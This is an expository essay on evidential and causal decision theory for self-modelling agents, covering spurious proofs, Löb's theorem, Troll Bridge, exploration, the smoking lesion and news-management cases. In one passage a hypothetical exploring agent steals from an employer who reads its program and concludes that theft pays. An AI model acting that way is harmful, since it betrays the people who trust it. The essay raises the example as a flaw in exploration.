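If Levi and Spohn are right, the man in Damascus has no act probability for going to Aleppo. He then can't have a definite credence about where Death is either, because that credence and the accuracy of Death's forecasts would together determine the missing act probability. He therefore has no causal values that could shift, and CDT gives him no recommendation. In Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma, a causal agent can still argue from dominance, which needs no credences in the states.

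If P(s | a) is defined as a ratio with P(a) in the denominator, V is undefined too. But the agent can treat P(s | a) as basic. The man may believe that the forecast is 99% accurate whichever city he chooses, which is enough to calculate a V of 0.01 for staying and −0.09 for going. Levi says that the versions of expected utility theory that survive his argument evaluate each option by the probabilities of its consequences given that option, without assigning probabilities to the options. Gaifman credits Spohn with observing that maximising expected utility requires only these conditional probabilities.

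Levi does not go on to recommend one-boxing, because he understands the predictor's reliability differently. He takes it to be the probability of a choice given the forecast, and calculating V requires the probability of the forecast given the choice. Suppose that 99% of those forecast to take one box do so, and 99% of those forecast to take two boxes do so. If f is the agent's credence that the forecast was one box, then

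P(full | one box) = 0.99f / (0.99f + 0.01(1 − f))

This is 0.99 if f is 0.5, but only 0.5 if f is 0.01. The agent needs a value for f, and the denominator is then its probability that it will take one box. Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. His conclusion doesn't follow if the problem states the predictor's accuracy for each choice, as in the version where the predictor is 99% accurate whichever choice the agent makes.

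Demski's argument can't be defended this way. The price of his contract includes P(a), so an agent without act probabilities would have no price to buy it at.

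## Acts the agent is almost sure it will not take

An agent that conditions on its own acts needs P(s | a) for every act it compares, including those it will reject. If the agent is certain that it won't take a, P(s | a) is 0/0, so V(a) is undefined. If it is almost certain, V(a) is defined but depends on the rare circumstances that would lead the agent to take a, and these may have little to do with whether taking a is a good idea.

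An agent's certainty about its own act is hard to rule out. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) considers a deterministic agent in a deterministic environment. A sufficiently accurate description of that environment gives probability 0 to every act except the one the agent will take, so the agent can't calculate V for the alternatives. Demski and Garrabrant add that standard Bayesian models assign probability 1 to every logical truth, so a Bayesian agent that knows its own program knows what the program will do. Real agents can't work out everything that follows from what they know, but they may still work out which act they will take.

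### The cosmic ray problem

One objection to Demski's bets involved a cosmic ray and a path that the agent had good reason to avoid. The ray causes more trouble when the agent ought to take the path. Suppose that going left is worth 0 and going right is worth 10. There is a one in a million chance that a cosmic ray will hit the agent's circuits and send it right, and the damage costs 1,000. Let c be the agent's credence that it will go right by choice. Then

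P(ray | right) = 0.000001 / (0.000001 + c)

V(right) = 10 − 1,000 × P(ray | right)

while V(left) is 0.

| Credence in going right by choice | P(ray given right) | V(right) |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 99.9% | −989 |
| One in a million | 50% | −490 |
| One in ten thousand | 0.99% | 0.1 |
| One in a thousand | 0.1% | 9 |

V(right) is 0 when P(ray | right) is 1/100, which happens when the agent is 99 times as likely to go right by choice as because of a ray. The threshold for c is therefore 0.000099, or just under one in ten thousand. The agent goes left if c is below this threshold and right if c is above it.

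Both beliefs are self-confirming. An agent that starts at one in a billion goes left and has good reason to remain confident that it will go left. If it faces the choice a million times, it will go right about once, because of a ray, and the damage will be what it expected. An agent that starts at one in a thousand goes right. As it becomes sure of this, V(right) rises to about 9.999.

The proof that conditional values stay constant during deliberation doesn't apply here, because P(ray | right) changes. If the agent starts to favour the right path because it looks good, it becomes more likely to go right by choice but no more likely to meet a ray, so P(ray | right) falls.

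The agent that goes left has made no factual error, because among agents with its habits, 999 in 1,000 of those that go right have been hit. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that undefined probabilities are only part of the problem. Conditioning on an act also changes the agent's beliefs about what might cause it to take that act, even when those causes are irrelevant to what the act would achieve. In their version, an agent that supposes it takes the best act infers that it must be damaged, and so would pay a large sum to have itself reset.

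The agent could condition on its decision instead of its movement. If the ray only turns the robot's wheels, deciding to go right is no evidence of a ray, and the decision has a conditional value of 9.999. But the ray may instead corrupt the calculation that produces the decision, in which case deciding to go right is as much evidence of a ray as going right is.

An agent that intervenes avoids the problem in either version. Its act doesn't cause the ray, so

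U(right) = 10 − 1,000 × 0.000001 = 9.999

whatever it expects to do.

### The five-and-ten problem

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that wants only money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If it is certain it will take the $5, V($10) is 0/0, so its choice depends on how its program handles an undefined number. As Jessica Taylor points out in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, the agent could end up always taking the $5, which would make its certainty correct.

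Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent that reasons without probabilities can also end up taking the $5. Their agent knows its own program and knows that it will receive whatever it takes. It searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. Surprisingly, a long enough search always finds such a proof, so the agent takes the $5.

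The explanation is a result that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal theories that can describe their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. One might expect such a theory to prove, for any sentence P, that if P is provable then P is true. By Löb's theorem, it can do this only for sentences that it proves anyway. With □P for "P is provable", the theorem is

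if □P → P is provable, then P is provable.

The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose the theory proves □P → P. If L is provable, then so are "if L is provable, then P" and "L is provable". Together these give a proof of P, and by the supposition P is then true. This argument can be formalized in the theory, so the theory proves "if L is provable, then P", which is equivalent to L. The theory therefore proves L, so it also proves that L is provable, and from these it derives P.

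Löb's theorem implies a better-known result, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives it as the claim that no sufficiently strong mathematical theory can prove its own consistency. When P is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, "if P is provable, then P" amounts to "P is not provable", and hence to the claim that the theory is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves this also proves that 0 = 1, so it is inconsistent.

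For the agent with the two bills, let P be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get 5, and if I take the $10, I get 0".

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. The agent's search then finds a proof of it. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the $5.
3. The agent gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10. In standard logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its condition is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
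5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this itself, because the steps use only its own program and the rule for payment.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The sentence about the $10 is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10, and the agent doesn't take it because it has proved the sentence. Thinking longer won't correct the agent's mistake, because nothing in the proof is false.

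It does matter that this agent takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 when it doesn't. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that looks for any proof about the results of its acts, shortest first. It takes the $10, because it is easy to prove that each bill is worth its face value. But spurious proofs can be short too. If an equivalent but more complicated rule determines the payment, the proof of each bill's value gets longer while the spurious proofs don't get much longer, so with a complicated enough rule the agent finds a spurious proof first.

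People don't seem to have this difficulty. Someone who knows they will take the $10 may believe something strange about taking the $5, such as that they would do it only if they had gone blind. This does no harm because the belief is about the worse bill.

### Keeping every act possible

An obvious remedy is for the agent to give every act a probability above zero, so that V is defined for all of them. Even if the agent knows its program perfectly, it can't be sure that its hardware will run the program correctly.

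The cosmic ray problem shows that positive probability isn't enough, since the agent there assigned it to both paths. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* notes more generally that an agent's conditional credences tend to be less accurate when the condition is improbable. Uncertainty about the situation may not help with spurious proofs either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the usual reasoning on the assumption that it does.

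Designers can instead use epsilon-exploration, the forced random acts that came up in an objection to Demski's bets. Suppose the agent takes each bill at least once in a thousand choices. It then finds that V($5) is 5 and V($10) is 10, so it takes the $10 whenever it isn't exploring. The exploration costs it half a cent per choice on average.

In the two-paths case, the agent has to explore often enough. If it explores the right path once in a billion choices, V(right) is still about −989. It has to go right at random at least 99 times for every time a ray sends it there. Designers who don't know how often the agent malfunctions, or how much harm the malfunctions do, can't be sure what rate of exploration is enough.

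The agent must also be unable to tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise, it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing from it about ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the agent should do something else whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

Exploring can be dangerous. If some doors in a building might release something that would kill everyone, an agent that tries every act now and then will eventually open them. An agent that leaves them shut may never learn whether they were safe, but that seems worth accepting to avoid the risk.

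Even when exploration is safe, its results can mislead. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an exploring agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its program and wants to hire someone who wouldn't steal. She may be unable to foresee a random theft, or may see no point in punishing a single anomaly, so the agent learns that stealing has good results. If it then decided to steal routinely, she would see this in its program and not hire it. The agent has learned what happens when it steals unpredictably, which differs from what would happen if it stole because it thought stealing was best.

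Learning can correct an agent's beliefs only about acts it continues to take. An agent that expects 0.5 from an act but gets 0 every time will learn that its expectation is wrong. Demski (2018) says that his own arguments in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* have the same limit, which he calls a major caveat. The bets in those arguments therefore give no reason to trust conditional values for acts the agent is almost sure it will not take, where those values are least reliable.

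### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule could avoid the drawbacks of regular exploration because it applies only when an agent gives an act a probability of zero. The agent then immediately takes that act. If it could prove that it wouldn't take the $10, it would take the $10. So unless its logic is inconsistent, it can't prove in advance which act it will take, and the spurious proof about the $10 fails.

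Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a case in which the chicken rule causes a different problem. An agent can cross a bridge or stay put. Crossing safely is worth 10, and staying is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

In the simplest version, the agent acts on what it can prove in Peano arithmetic, and the troll blows up the bridge only if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The agent proves that crossing would lead to an explosion, so it doesn't cross. This choice is understandable, since the agent can't prove that its own logic is consistent. But its reason is odd, because it concludes that the bridge *would* explode, not just that it might.

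The choice also looks wrong in a version with probabilities. The agent is certain of anything it can prove. It crosses if its credence that it will cross is 0, and it stays if its credence that it will stay is 0. Otherwise, it takes the act with the higher conditional value, or stays if the values are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because its credence in crossing was 0.

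Let B be the sentence "if I cross, I get −10". The agent reasons as follows.

1. Suppose that B is provable and that I cross.
2. I am certain of whatever is provable, so crossing can't have had the higher conditional value. It would have been worth −10, and staying is worth 0.
3. I must therefore have crossed because my credence in crossing was 0. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
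4. So if B is provable, B is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, B is provable.

The agent is now certain that crossing leads to −10, so it stays. Even if the loss from the explosion were only a millionth of a unit, the agent would still forgo 10 units to avoid it. A sensible agent would weigh the risk by setting the value of crossing at 10 − 20i, where i is its credence that it would be crossing for the bad reason. This value is positive as long as i is below one half.

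In the comments on *Troll Bridge*, one reader argues that the reasoning looks sane when put differently. If the agent crossed, it would have to have proved that crossing was a good idea, so its logic would be inconsistent and the bridge would explode. Demski agrees that the reasoning isn't obviously pathological. But he compares it to a chess player who considers a move, thinks "I would have to be insane to play that", and concludes that the rest of the game would go badly. The player has to work out what the move leads to before deciding whether it is insane, because otherwise a good move could look bad only because the player never makes it.

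Random exploration doesn't help if the troll also counts it as a bad reason for crossing. Demski describes a learning agent that uses logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before proving or refuting them. This agent may cross safely many times, gaining 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops crossing. He doesn't include the proof for this case. It is unclear how far the argument applies to agents with a limited search, because a system that can prove only finitely many things doesn't contain Peano arithmetic, and Löb's theorem may not hold for it.

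An agent that learns only from rewards and does no logical reasoning does better. If it starts out expecting crossing to go well, it crosses and keeps crossing. The argument is therefore a problem for agents that reason about their own programs. Demski sees a catch-22 for these agents, since they need something like the chicken rule to block spurious proofs, but the rule makes another spurious-looking proof possible. He also takes seriously the possibility that the problem is too hard to solve and that agents will have to live with it.

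### Limits of trembling choices

Taylor noticed that the mistaken belief in the five-and-ten problem disappears if the agent gives taking the $10 any positive probability, because its conditional values are then exactly right. Suppose it takes the $10 by accident with probability ε. Its conditional value, V($10), is 10 for every positive ε, however small, so we can use the limit to define it as 10 at ε = 0, where the ratio is 0/0. Game theorists use a similar idea, called trembling-hand perfection, to rule out equilibria that depend on players never making a mistake.

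Her construction has to handle an agent that asks an oracle about itself. An oracle here is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. The agent asks whether it is more likely to win if it takes one act or the other, and acts on the answer. The oracle's answers must therefore be accurate about an agent whose behaviour depends on them.

An ordinary oracle of this kind may give any answer when the condition has probability zero. The agent may therefore take either the $5 or the $10 and believe that taking the other would be a disaster. To avoid this, Taylor starts by choosing an oracle at random, with a positive probability for every possible oracle. Some oracles recommend the $5 and others the $10, so the agent has some chance of taking either. She then allows only answers that are limits of accurate answers about such agents. She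 proves that a set of such answers always exists for a finite collection of programs, and that an agent relying on it always takes the $10. The agent never has to explore, because only the imaginary agents used to define the limits make mistakes.

For choices among more than two acts, Taylor splits the agent into a chain of smaller agents, each of which either takes an act or passes control to the next one. If the first expects the second to choose badly, it will never pass control, so the second has no incentive to choose well. She at first thought the trembles prevented this, but later added a note that they sometimes don't. She also left open whether a version of Troll Bridge would defeat her agent.

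Taking limits doesn't solve the cosmic ray problem. Suppose the agent normally goes left but goes right by mistake with probability ε, while the chance of a ray stays at one in a million. As ε approaches 0, the probability of a ray given that the agent goes right approaches 1, so V(right) approaches 10 − 1,000 = −990. The limit is well defined, and an agent that uses it keeps going left. If the chance of a ray also shrinks to 0, the result depends on which probability shrinks faster. The method works for the $10 bill because the agent gets $10 however it comes to take the bill.

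Demski considers whether causal values should also be limits of trembling choices. The agent would then take every act with positive probability at each stage before the limit, so his arguments for making causal values match conditional ones would apply to all of its acts. He admits this would be persuasive only if there were a reason to impose the requirement on CDT.

### Conditional probability without the ratio

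As the discussion of Levi and Spohn showed, an agent can treat P(s | a) as basic instead of calculating it from P(a). Karl Popper's axioms for such conditional probabilities allow conditions with probability zero. The agent can then be certain that it will take the $5 and still hold that if it takes the $10, it gets $10.

The axioms don't require the agent to expect $10 if it takes the $10, though. They constrain how its conditional credences fit together, and an agent that expects to get nothing if it takes the $10 may satisfy them just as well. Someone still has to supply the right conditional credences, and the agent can't learn them from an act it never takes.

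The approach also has trouble with agents that know their own programs. If the program logically determines that the agent takes the $5, then "I take the $10" contradicts something the agent can prove. Popper's axioms give every claim a probability of 1 conditional on a contradiction, so getting $10 and getting nothing are both certain given that the agent takes the $10. This resembles the spurious proof, in which a false condition makes any "if" sentence true. Demski and Garrabrant therefore think that a full account would have to cover logically impossible suppositions, which most theories of counterfactuals leave out.

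### Whether intervening escapes the trouble

Taylor first raised the five-and-ten problem in a comment on a post by Paul Christiano, who had given a basic argument for EDT and answered the most common objections to it. She pointed out that CDT never produces undefined values, and that he hadn't mentioned this. Christiano (2018) acknowledges in *EDT vs CDT 2: Conditioning on the impossible* that he had left out an important argument for CDT.

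Taylor's argument is about how an agent following each theory would model the world. An evidential agent with unlimited computing power would construct every possible world and then condition on its act. But each of these worlds contains a copy of the agent doing the same calculation, so the calculation never ends without some way of settling on a consistent answer. A causal agent's worlds also contain copies of it, but the intervention sets the act from outside, overriding whatever the copy would have chosen. The agent can therefore ignore the copy when modeling the world, at least when the world contains no predictors or other agents.

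Intervening also gives the right answer at the bridge. The agent considers crossing while leaving its credence that its logic is sound unchanged, so it can calculate 10 − 20i and cross if i is small. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski reports that Eisenstat originally presented Troll Bridge as an argument for CDT. Demski was sceptical for a long time, but he agrees that CDT is an easy way to pass the test. By CDT he means any theory that evaluates acts by what would happen if the agent took them, whether or not it works this out from physical causes.

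However, the agent needs a source for its causal values. The utilities in the formula for U already include the fact that taking the $10 pays $10. Demski and Garrabrant observe that someone outside the problem can easily supply such facts, because describing a decision problem already separates the agent from its environment, and the describer can then try different agents in that environment. An agent inside the world takes only one of its possible acts, so it can't observe how the environment would respond to each of them.

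Soares and Fallenstein make a similar complaint about causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. To intervene, the agent finds the node for its act, cuts the arrows that lead into it and sets its value. But a detailed model of a computer contains transistors and no node labelled "the agent's act". It can be hard to pick out which transistors make up the act if, for example, the agent runs on several machines. Treating the act as a single node and cutting the arrows into it also removes the process that produces the act, which can matter to the decision. For example, if some acts take more computation than others, the agent may need to consider whether computing an act would make it overheat.

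In a deterministic world, intervening also means imagining something that couldn't happen. The past and the laws of nature together fix the act, so a different act requires a different past or a broken law. Taylor notes that breaking a law might itself have important consequences. Suppose a machine would destroy the world if it detected any violation of physics. An agent that imagined its alternatives as such violations would expect every act but one to destroy the world. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses the phrase "impossible interventions" in its diagnosis of what is wrong with CDT.

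Gallow has tried to show that choosing differently would have required neither a different past nor a broken law, but Schwarz, in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, isn't convinced. Cian Dorr accepts that in a deterministic world, the past would have been different if you had acted differently. A causal theorist who accepts Dorr's view and asks what would happen if the agent took each act will give the advice that Ahmed favours in his examples about deterministic laws. Ahmed objects that a theory relying on this kind of dependence no longer deserves to be called causal. Schwarz isn't happy with the version of causal decision theory based on Dorr's view either, but would prefer it to EDT.

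So intervening relies on an assumption about what would happen if the agent acted differently, but it still has an advantage in the cosmic ray problem. A causal agent can avoid a good path forever only if its model of the path is wrong, for instance because it thinks the path itself damages circuits, whereas the agent that conditions avoids the path even though its model is accurate.

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment proposes using both CDT and EDT. The agent should evaluate each act on the assumption that the act is compatible with all the facts its decision doesn't affect. An agent considering taking the $10 would therefore ignore the possibility that the past and the laws have already ruled that out. The agent should use EDT on the assumption that the unaffected facts determine what it does, and CDT on the assumption that they don't. Kment thinks both are needed because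 Newcomb's problem supports CDT while some of Ahmed's examples support EDT.

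## Acts that are evidence of what they do not bring about

The agent in the cosmic ray problem misjudged a path because it almost never took that path. Conditioning can also give bad advice about acts that an agent takes often. In the smoking lesion problem, a brain lesion causes a serious disease and also makes people more likely to smoke, while smoking itself does no harm. Smoking is worth 10 to the agent, and having the lesion costs it 100. The probability of the lesion is 0.8 given that the agent smokes and 0.2 given that it abstains, so

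V(smoke) = 10 − 0.8 × 100 = −70

V(abstain) = −0.2 × 100 = −20

An agent that conditions on its act therefore abstains. It gives up 10 and gets nothing in return, because abstaining doesn't affect whether it has the lesion. If p is its credence that it has the lesion, U(smoke) = 10 − 100p and U(abstain) = −100p, so smoking is better by 10 for any p.

The calculation has the same form as in Newcomb's problem, but someone who takes one box there may still want to smoke here. The predictor responds to how people choose, so agents who follow EDT get more money than agents who follow CDT. But whether someone has the lesion doesn't depend on how they make decisions, so agents who follow EDT would have it as often as anyone else and would also miss out on smoking.

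### The tickle defence

In the early 1980s, Ellery Eells argued that EDT doesn't recommend abstaining in cases like this. The lesion has to influence the choice, presumably by giving people a desire to smoke. An agent can feel this desire, or "tickle", and update on it before acting.

Suppose that the lesion affects smoking only by producing a craving. The figures below describe 800 people and fit the probabilities above. The lesion is present in 320 of the 400 smokers and 80 of the 400 abstainers.

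| | People | With the lesion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craving, smokes | 350 | 315 | 90% |
| Craving, abstains | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| No craving, smokes | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| No craving, abstains | 350 | 35 | 10% |

Among people with the craving, smokers and abstainers have the lesion equally often. In symbols,

P(lesion | craving, smoke) = P(lesion | craving, abstain) = P(lesion | craving)

and the same holds for people without the craving. The craving is then said to screen off the lesion from the act. An agent that has the craving and knows it calculates V(smoke) as 10 − 90 = −80 and V(abstain) as −90. One that lacks the craving but would still enjoy smoking gets 0 and −10. Smoking wins by 10 in both cases, as it does under CDT.

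The defence requires that the lesion influence the choice only through the craving, and that the agent know whether it has the craving. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, treats the defence as one example of a general strategy, in which a sophisticated evidential theorist conditions on whatever produces a misleading correlation between act and outcome, and so reaches the causal theorist's answer without using causal probabilities.

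Demski gives a similar defence of EDT in the comments on his post *Smoking Lesion Steelman*. One reader described an agent that can attempt a mission worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails. A calculation that lowers the agent's payoff by 10 will tell it whether its chance of success is 99% or 1%, which the agent initially thinks are equally likely. The reader argued that an EDT agent might attempt the mission without calculating, because agents that attempt it have usually found that their chance is 99%, which would make an attempt worth 89. Demski answered that the agent knows it hasn't done the calculation. Given that knowledge, an immediate attempt is worth −450, while calculating first is worth 34.5.

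However, Eells's defence may also imply that EDT recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which one-boxers would reject. Eells thought it did, because he took the agent's beliefs and desires to screen off its choice from the prediction there too. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, consider it unclear whether the defence works in that case.

Demski thinks the original smoking problem is inconsistent. It assumes that people with the lesion smoke more than others, but EDT agents who believed this would all abstain, with or without the lesion. The figures of 0.8 and 0.2 must come from people who decide in some other way. If everyone followed EDT, wanted the same things and occasionally smoked at random, smoking would be no evidence of the lesion. It would then look better than abstaining by 10, so everyone would smoke, whether or not they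 had the lesion.

### Robots that cannot observe what they want

In his post, Demski tries to give a steelman of the smoking lesion, meaning the strongest available version of the argument. His robots have two parts. One holds the robot's credences, and the other combines them with the robot's utilities to evaluate each act. The first part can't observe the second and has no information about the utilities, so the robot feels no tickle that would reveal what it wants and can learn this only from what it does.

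Half of the robots are smoke-lovers, for whom smoking is worth 10. For the rest, it is worth −1 because of the expense. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every robot on it, whether or not it smokes. All robots value being destroyed at −100. Each robot knows all of this but doesn't know its own type.

Suppose that the robots follow EDT, apart from a small exploration rate at which they smoke at random. The others have no reason to smoke, so they do it only at this rate. Let smoke-lovers smoke k times as often. Then

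P(smoke-lover | smoke) = k / (k + 1)

while P(smoke-lover | abstain) stays very close to 0.5, because nearly all robots of both types abstain. For a smoke-lover,

V(smoke) = 10 − 100k / (k + 1)

V(abstain) = −50

If both types smoked equally often, k would be 1 and smoking would be worth −40, so smoke-lovers would start to smoke more. If they smoked whenever they could, smoking would be almost certain proof that the hunter was coming and would be worth about −90, so they would stop. Smoking and not smoking are worth the same when k is 1.5. With an exploration rate of one in a thousand, a smoke-lover smokes about 1.5 times in a thousand, and the rest of the time it gives up 10 and gains nothing in return. A smoke-lover that followed CDT would always smoke.

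One reader derived this result and confirmed it with a simulation. The evidence matters less when nearly all robots are smoke-lovers, because abstaining then gives a robot little reassurance that it isn't one. If 95% of robots are smoke-lovers, about 53% of the smoke-lovers smoke.

Demski admits that this is a bad way to design an agent. But he doesn't think it unrealistic, and he considers it a reasonable model of one way in which people don't know their own values. His tentative diagnosis is that CDT and EDT would agree for an agent that could condition on all the inputs to its decision. If I stands for those inputs, then

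P(s | I, a) = P(s | I)

and so the conditional value of each act, given I, equals its causal value. EDT goes wrong when the agent can't observe some of I. Intervening removes correlations that the missing information would have screened off.

Another reader attributed the problem to how the robots calculate expected utility. A smoke-lover allows that it may be the other type, but uses a smoke-lover's utilities in either case. If it used the utilities of whichever type it might be in each case, both types would calculate the same values and make the same choice, so the choice would not be evidence of a robot's type. Smoking would be worth −45.5 and abstaining −50, so every robot would smoke, including those that dislike it.

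The same reader changed the payoffs to produce a case against CDT. The robots no longer care about being destroyed. A smoke-lover now gets 10 from smoking if the hunter is coming and −90 if not. The other type gets −100 from smoking either way, and abstaining is worth 0. The hunter still destroys every smoke-lover, so any smoke-lover would get 10 from smoking. A smoke-lover that follows CDT and has a credence of 0.5 that it is one values smoking at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 90 = −40, so it abstains. A smoke-lover that follows EDT reasons that only a smoke-lover would choose to smoke, so it values smoking at 10 and smokes.

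A third reader thought CDT's caution was correct for a robot with no information about its own preferences. The example troubled Demski more, and he suggested a rule that scores an act by how much better it is than the alternative, once the agent has updated on taking it. Gallow and Barnett use the same measure for degrees of ratifiability. Under this rule, Demski's smoke-lovers should smoke, but in the new case abstaining can score 40 and smoking only 10. Demski conceded that the rule achieved less than he had thought.

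### Paying to make bad news less informative

Robots with such a strange design are perhaps a weak reason to reject conditioning. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a case in which the agent knows exactly what it wants. They defend Lewis's charge that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". They don't think Newcomb's problem establishes the charge, because other theories, such as functional decision theory, also recommend taking one box, for different reasons.

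In their case, kidnappers have tossed a fair coin to decide whether to release John (heads) or torture him (tails). He then goes through two rounds. In each, a light flashes red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads, and otherwise flashes green. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later light will be red. After the first round, the kidnappers erase his memory of it. John is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

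Paying can't change how the coin landed, but EDT still recommends it. To see why, suppose 2,000 prisoners always pay and 2,000 never do, and the coin lands tails for half of each group.

| | Red lights after tails | Red lights after heads | Share after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pay | 1,800 | 200 | 90% |
| Always pay | 1,890 | 290 | 86.7% |

The payers have made themselves see extra red lights, so each red light is weaker evidence that they face torture. If John pays, his credence that he faces torture is about 0.867, compared with 0.9 if he doesn't. This difference is worth far more to him than a dollar or two. But the kidnappers torture 1,000 prisoners in each group, and the payers have lost money.

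Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a migraine-prediction company to add false alarms to its warnings. Each warning would then be less worrying, but the customer would have just as many migraines. EDT wouldn't recommend buying the false alarms, since the risk of a migraine is the same either way. But if a customer received a warning, EDT would count it as good news to learn that they had bought the false alarms earlier. John pays now because paying is evidence that he also pays in the other round.

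EDT also recommended paying to avoid information in Gallow's case of the orphan Oliver, where the information would have led the agent to make a choice that it thought worse beforehand. John does not have that reason, because nothing he does later depends on what he learns from the light.

One objection is to the figures of 0.867 and 0.9. Under the Relevance Limiting Thesis, John learns from seeing red now only that he sees red at least once. His credence in torture is then 0.495/0.59, or about 0.84, whether he pays or not, so under EDT he should keep his money. Isaacs and Levinstein answer that most philosophers reject this thesis, and that a small change to the case makes it irrelevant. In the changed case, a second coin determines which of the two lights is bright and which is dim, so John can't have the same experience twice. All the major views about such cases then give 0.867 and 0.9.

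An evidentialist could instead require John's choice to be ratifiable. Not paying passes this test, since it saves a dollar whatever the coin did. Isaacs and Levinstein object that such a requirement can forbid every option, as it does in Damascus. An evidentialist who adopts the requirement also no longer relies on conditioning alone.

Ahmed argues that a theory deserves comparison with an ostrich only if it recommends manipulating one's beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem wonderful. EDT doesn't recommend the pill. Isaacs and Levinstein accept this but think John's payment is a mistake whatever one calls it.

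The tickle defence doesn't help, because no feeling John has before choosing will be better evidence of his behaviour in the other round than the choice itself. A more promising reply is to have him make the comparison before he sees any light. At that point he would have put the chance of torture at one half whether or not he was going to be a payer, so a rule chosen then would save him the dollar.

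### Leaving a computer alone

Vassend's argument against EDT involves no strange correlation between acts and states. You have a computer that works well but sometimes freezes, there is no repair shop nearby, and you know nothing about computers. You can try to fix it or leave it alone. It seems best to leave it alone, for two reasons:

1. Doing nothing doesn't change the probability that the computer will work.
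2. Trying to fix it lowers that probability.

Vassend thinks people often decide in this way without having any precise probabilities. But if both reasons are statements about conditional probability, they contradict each other. Let W be the claim that the computer works next week. By the law of total probability,

P(W) = P(leave) P(W | leave) + P(fix) P(W | fix)

so P(W) is an average of the other two probabilities. If P(W | leave) equals P(W) and P(W | fix) is lower, the average is lower than P(W), which is impossible. Conditioning on common causes doesn't remove the contradiction, since the law also holds after any such conditioning. The derivation does need P(fix) to be above zero. An agent that is certain it will leave the computer alone can accept both reasons.

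CDT avoids the contradiction by using more than one probability distribution. Vassend illustrates this with a machine that works when its two switches match. Suppose the first switch is equally likely to be on or off, and the second copies it 90% of the time. Left alone, the machine works with probability 0.9. If you force the second switch into either position, you break its connection to the first, and the machine works with probability 0.5. A causal theorist uses the original distribution to evaluate doing nothing and a new one to evaluate forcing the switch.

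An evidentialist can reply by giving up the first reason. Suppose the computer freezes about once every three weeks, so that P(W | leave) is 2/3. If there is a 10% chance that you will try to fix it, and a 30% chance that it will work if you do, P(W) is 0.63. In this case, leaving it alone raises the probability of W slightly, from 0.63 to 0.67, and is still the better act.

Vassend objects that your credence in W should match the computer's record of 2/3, and that you shouldn't have to consider your own plans before estimating how reliable the computer is. This objection seems weak. The record describes a computer that nobody was tampering with, so it is evidence about P(W | leave). If you might open the case with a screwdriver tomorrow, you should be a little less confident that the computer will work.

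A second reply is that EDT specifies how an agent should use its conditional credences, but not how it should form them. An evidentialist may include the act in the model of the two switches and assign a probability of 0.5 to the machine's working, given that you force a switch. Vassend accepts that this gives the right answer but thinks the 0.5 comes from causal reasoning. If evidentialists can use such reasoning freely, they could also set P(lesion | smoke) equal to P(lesion | do(smoke)), and EDT and causal decision theory would no longer differ.

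However, someone who had watched many amateurs repair computers could learn P(W | fix) from how often the repairs worked, without making any causal assumptions. Vassend's example is therefore strongest for agents who have never seen anyone try the act and must infer its results from how the system operates.

### Kment's hybrid

Kment's proposal to combine the two theories depends on which facts aren't causal consequences of the agent's decision. These include the laws of nature, the past and the parts of the future that the decision doesn't influence.

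He supports the proposal with a bet that he takes from Ahmed. The agent is certain that the past and the laws determine everything it does. It can raise its arm or keep it down, with these payoffs:

| | The past and the laws require the arm to stay down | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| Raise it | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

Raising the arm pays $9 more in each column, so CDT recommends it. But an agent that keeps its arm down is certain to win $1, while one that raises it is certain to lose $1, because the past and the laws then can't have required the arm to stay down. Dominance reasoning gives bad advice here, and Kment uses this to justify restricting it in Newcomb's problem too.

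Let D be the claim that the unaffected facts settle whether the agent takes act a, and let C be the claim that they are compatible with a. Kment's value for the act is

P(D | C) × V(a | D) + P(not D | C) × U(a | not D)

This is a weighted average of a conditional value and a causal value, so an agent certain of D follows EDT and an agent certain that D is false follows CDT.

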